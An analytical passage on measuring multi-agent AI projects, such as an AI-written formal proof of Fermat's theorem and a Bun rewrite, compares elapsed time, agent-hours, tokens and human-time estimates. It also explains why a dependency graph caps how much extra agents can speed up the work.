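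*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that dozens of agents took part. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn puts their output at about 6 billion tokens. These figures are hard to reconcile with the speeds that ordinary users get. At 47 tokens per second, 6 billion tokens take about 35,500 hours, or 11 days of nonstop writing by 134 agents. Each agent in a team of 50 would have to write 126 tokens per second without stopping to run a tool. Perhaps the internal model ran faster, the agents started subagents that nobody counted, or the tokens include work done outside the 11 days. Multiplying the number of agents by the number of days is risky when the number of agents is given only as "dozens".

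People gave little mathematical guidance, but they reorganised the work. Wallstreetcn reports that the first agents lost track of the project as it grew, and that their code makes up only about 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate. The team then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that arranges the theorems in a graph of their dependencies. An agent could use the graph to see what had been proved and what to work on next.

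A graph like this also limits how much extra agents can help. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 theorems that each take an agent an hour, and the longest chain in which each theorem depends on the previous one is 40 theorems long. The proof will take at least 40 hours, however many agents work on it.

| Agents | Shortest possible elapsed time | Agents × elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 agent-hours |
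| 10 | 100 hours | 1,000 agent-hours |
| 25 | 40 hours | 1,000 agent-hours |
| 1,000 | 40 hours | 40,000 agent-hours |

The proof takes 1,000 hours of active work in every row. With 1,000 agents, the ceiling is 40 times that figure because most of the agents have nothing to do.

The example is realistic. In November, Martin reported that a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 had reproduced a formal proof of the theorem. If the September proof took 35,500 agent-hours and the work could be divided perfectly, 1,000 agents could do it in a day and a half. A drop from 11 days to a day and a half would then reflect a larger team, not a more capable agent.

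### A human time for the proof is a guess

The obvious comparison is with the project that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched in 2024 to formalize the theorem in Lean. Anthropic calls it a multi-year community effort. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) compares the 11 days with the years that people expected the work to take.

But Buzzard's project doesn't measure how long the same task takes people. In his blog post *FLT* (Xena, 2026), he explains that Anthropic formalized a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, while he has been working on a more modern proof. His project was also unfinished, and its length in calendar years doesn't show how many hours people worked on it.

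Claude started with an existing proof, so its 11 days are not comparable to the 350 years that mathematicians spent looking for one. Wallstreetcn still compares the two, which would make Claude more than 11,000 times as fast.

The length of the proof doesn't help much in estimating how long a person would take either. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, writing 13 million lines would take a person 65 working years. But a mathematician would probably write far fewer lines, since Claude's proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Timing experts on a random sample of the roughly 29,500 intermediate theorems would give a real estimate, but only for Claude's proof, and a person might prove the result differently.

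Here are the four projects side by side:

| | C compiler | Bun | GitHub | Fermat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 14 days | 11 days | 102 days | 11 days |
| Agents | 16 | Up to 64 | At least 15 sessions for one component | Dozens |
| Agent-hour ceiling | 5,376 | 16,896 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tokens written | 140 million | 690 million | Unknown (cost $120,000) | About 6 billion |
| Human supervision | Carlini built the tests and unblocked the agents | Sumner monitored most days | Three weeks of Toub's time, plus colleagues' reviews | Little guidance on the mathematics, but a new platform |
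| Human estimate | None | Three engineers for about a year | A team for a year or two | None for the same proof |
| Source of the estimate | – | Sumner's judgement | Toub's judgement | – |

Both human estimates come from the engineer who led the project, and neither is based on timing anyone.

### Which unit to use

Elapsed time measures how long agents worked unsupervised only if the clock restarts whenever a person steps in. Willison quotes a developer who used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of the Ladybird web browser into Rust. The project took about two weeks, the same as the C compiler, but the developer steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. If he sent 300 prompts over ten eight-hour days, he stepped in every 16 minutes on average.

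The published accounts of the four projects don't give the longest time the agents worked without human input. OpenAI's *harness engineering*, which describes a product written by the company's own agents, comes closer by reporting that single runs regularly spend more than six hours on one task, often while the staff are asleep. Such run times are better evidence of unsupervised work than the length of a whole project.

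Agent-hours and tokens are better measures of effort. Both count all the agents' work, including failed attempts and duplicated work, and neither falls just because more agents share the job. When the model stays the same, tokens are more consistent, since faster generation reduces only agent-hours. Tokens are less reliable for comparing different models, because a token from a large model takes more computing power than one from a small model.

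Neither measures how much the agents accomplished. At about ten tokens per line, the C compiler's 100,000 lines contain about a million tokens, less than 1% of what the agents wrote. The rest was reasoning, tests, documentation and code they later replaced. Comparisons of token counts should also use only tokens written, because the counts of tokens read may not cover the same things. Sumner lists 5.9 billion newly read tokens and another 72 billion that the model re-read from a cache, while Carlini's 2 billion may leave out cached tokens.

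The size of a task should be measured in human working hours, such as the 6,000 estimated for Bun. But Bun can't go on METR's chart as a 6,000-hour task, because METR's long tasks have to be one connected piece of work. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, so the estimate averages about four hours per file, including repairs and testing. The model was a pre-release Claude Fable 5, which Sumner places in the same class as Claude Mythos. METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, so four-hour jobs would be well within the model's reach.

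Other parts of the project were harder to divide. Sumner wanted to split the new code into about 100 separately compiled parts, but many of them had circular dependencies. One group of agents had to work out where the interdependent code should go before another could move it. Comparing the rewrite with a time horizon would require knowing how long a person would take to resolve those dependencies, but Sumner estimates only the total time for the rewrite.
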